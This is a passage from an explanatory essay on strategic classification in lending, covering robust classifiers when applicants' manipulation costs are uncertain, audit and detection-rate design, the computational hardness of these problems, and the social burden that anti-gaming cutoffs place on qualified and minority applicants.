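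Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to specify a range of plausible costs and look for the linear classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over that range. Their version of the strategic hinge loss depends on the cost function only through k, the most that applicants can raise their total. The lender can therefore find the worst cost for a given classifier by sorting the records by the value of k at which each one's loss changes slope, then checking those values. This takes about nd + n log n steps for n records with d features.

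Finding the classifier itself is harder, because a qualified applicant's loss, max(0, 1 − w·x − b − k), isn't convex in the weights. Adding k turns it into max(k, 1 − w·x − b), which is convex. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore add a penalty equal to k times the share of qualified applicants. Standard methods can then minimize the worst case, and after T steps the result is within order 1/√T of the penalized problem's optimum.

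*Strategic Classification Made Practical* tests a similar approach on simulated data with two features. The designer's estimate of the costs was four times too high. A classifier trained on that estimate was 74% accurate, one trained for the worst case over a range of costs was 91%, and one trained on the true cost was nearly perfect.

The guarantee applies to the hinge loss, which can be much higher than the actual error rate, and only for costs within the chosen range. A wide range can also make the guarantee useless. If the lender knows only that applicants can add between 1.5 and 2.5 points, a cutoff of 8 limits the error to 5% when scores are spread evenly. But in the example with scores of 5.9 and 6.1, every cutoff misclassifies at least half the applicants for some number of added points in that range.

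### Using audits

A lender can also change the costs by checking what applicants report. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a designer who chooses a linear classifier and a detection rate for each feature applicants can fake. Unlike Hardt and colleagues, they also allow applicants to improve honestly.

In the example, an applicant is one point short of approval. Approval is worth 1 and being caught faking is worth −1, a difference of 2. The total cost of faking is therefore the effort plus twice the chance of being caught.

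| Way to gain the point | Effort | Total cost at 5% detection | Total cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes assets when the detection rate is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%. Lower rates would be enough, since detecting 20% of faked assets and 15% of faked incomes raises the total cost of faking either one to 0.6. But the lender must audit both features, because if it checked only assets more often, the applicant would fake income at a total cost of 0.4.

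Audits can make a useful but easily faked feature worth including again. They are especially valuable when qualified applicants already reach the feature's maximum value, because the lender then can't keep out imitators by raising the cutoff.

### When audits are hard to allocate

Choosing the detection rates becomes difficult when applicants have overlapping ways to cheat and the lender has a fixed limit on inspections. Suppose each type of applicant can fake either of two features, and deterring it requires a detection rate of ½ on both. If the rates may add up to at most k/2, the lender can protect k features. We can draw each feature as a point and each type of applicant as a line joining the two features it can fake. To deter as many types as possible, the lender must find the k points with the most lines among them. This is the densest k-subgraph problem. It is NP-hard because solving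 it would reveal whether some k points are all joined to one another, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

The problem becomes easy if the lender pays for each unit of auditing and can buy as much as it wants. Choosing which features to protect is then another maximum-weight closure problem, so a minimum cut finds the best plan. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti solve the general version, which allows any number of features per type and different detection thresholds, in polynomial time. Their method relies on supermodularity, which means that protecting one feature never makes it less worthwhile to protect another. This assumes that the lender values only deterrence. If it also values catching cheaters, supermodularity can fail.

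A lender with a fixed limit can't always avoid the difficulty by imagining a price for each protected feature and adjusting it until the best plan fits the limit. Suppose there are ten features and one type of applicant for each of the 45 pairs. The best plan protects all ten features if protecting each one costs less than 4.5 times the value of deterring one type, and none if it costs more. No price leads to a plan that protects exactly five.

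Under a fixed limit, even a nearly optimal plan can be hard to find. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, for some fixed percentage, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within that percentage of the optimum, unless every NP problem has a randomized algorithm that runs in subexponential time.

Choosing the classifier and the detection rates together takes time (Nd)^O(d) for N types of applicant and d features. Whether a type gives up, improves or fakes a particular feature depends on the signs of about d² polynomials in the weights, the cutoff and the detection rates. The roughly Nd² polynomials for all types divide the space of possible designs into (Nd)^O(d) cells. Each applicant responds the same way to every design in a cell, so the lender can find the best design in each cell and compare them. The exponent grows with d because the space has up to 2d + 1 dimensions. With 1,000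 types and 11 features, (Nd)^d is about 10⁴⁴. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe the algorithm as an "enumeration certificate" and not a practical procedure.

### Worst cases and real data

For a lender with 12,000 records, some of the hardness results matter little. With 100 clauses, the 3SAT reduction of Hardt and colleagues depends on accuracy differences of about 0.002 percentage points. With 1,000 test records, the measured accuracy of a rule that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The lender couldn't tell the optimal rule from a slightly worse one, so it loses little by failing to find the optimum. Other hardness results apply at a fixed error, but they rely on specially constructed populations.

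Mixed-integer solvers can often handle problems that are NP-hard in general. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that better algorithms and hardware together made these solvers 200 billion times faster over three decades, and that they now solve some problems with millions of variables. They succeed because many real problems have structure that lets them rule out most combinations early. If each additional yes-or-no variable doubled the running time, a speedup of 200 billion would allow only about 37 more variables. Solvers also compute a bound on how far the current solution is from the optimum, so a lender that stops the search early knows how much accuracy it might be giving up on the sample.

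Gradient methods have no such guarantee but can still do well. On several real data sets in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, including credit data, gradient-based strategic ERM came close to the accuracy an ordinary classifier achieves when no one games it. But the simulated applicants followed the cost function used in training, so the experiments show that the optimization works, not that real applicants would respond as predicted. A solver's proof of optimality also depends on the assumed costs, and for this lender, getting those costs wrong is probably a bigger risk than missing the optimum.

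### The cost to qualified applicants

Even a rule that is optimal for the lender can burden the people it should accept. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They assume that the cost of changing one's features rises with the increase in the predicted probability of repayment, and that changes that lower this probability are free. Every classifier is then equivalent to a cutoff on that probability. Raising the cutoff to counter gaming increases accuracy up to a point, but any such gain also increases the social burden.

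In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 10, qualification at 6 and a cost of 1 per point, raising the cutoff from 6 to 7 increases accuracy from 80% to 90% and qualified applicants' average cost by 0.125. Raising it from 7 to 8 increases accuracy to 100% but adds another 0.375 to that average, three times as much for the same gain in accuracy. A lender that cares about this burden might prefer 7, which is also a stable point. Milli and colleagues similarly argue for choosing stable cutoffs below the strategic optimum.

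With several features and a different cost function, the lender may be able to reduce the burden without losing much accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* adds a penalty for social burden to the training objective, and on credit data a mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. This result is compatible with the theorem of Milli and colleagues, because under their assumptions the lender can only move a single cutoff, while here it can choose among rules that weight the features differently.

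The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a linear cost, raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups, and it widened faster when scores were harder to improve. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) finds in simulations that even with a separate cutoff for each group, the gap can grow sharply as scores become more spread out.

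Audits can harm qualified applicants too, because they sometimes flag honest reports. Suppose 80% of applicants are qualified, the rest can get approved only by faking at an effort of 0.2, and being caught means a loss of 2, as before. A detection rate of 40% is enough to deter them. If audits flag honest applicants at a tenth of the detection rate, the lender's accuracy is then 96.8%. Raising detection to 100% deters nobody else and lowers accuracy to 92%.

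The lender could also get the same deterrence from fewer checks and harsher penalties, such as an 8% detection rate and a loss of 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, total welfare can be higher with more checks and milder penalties.
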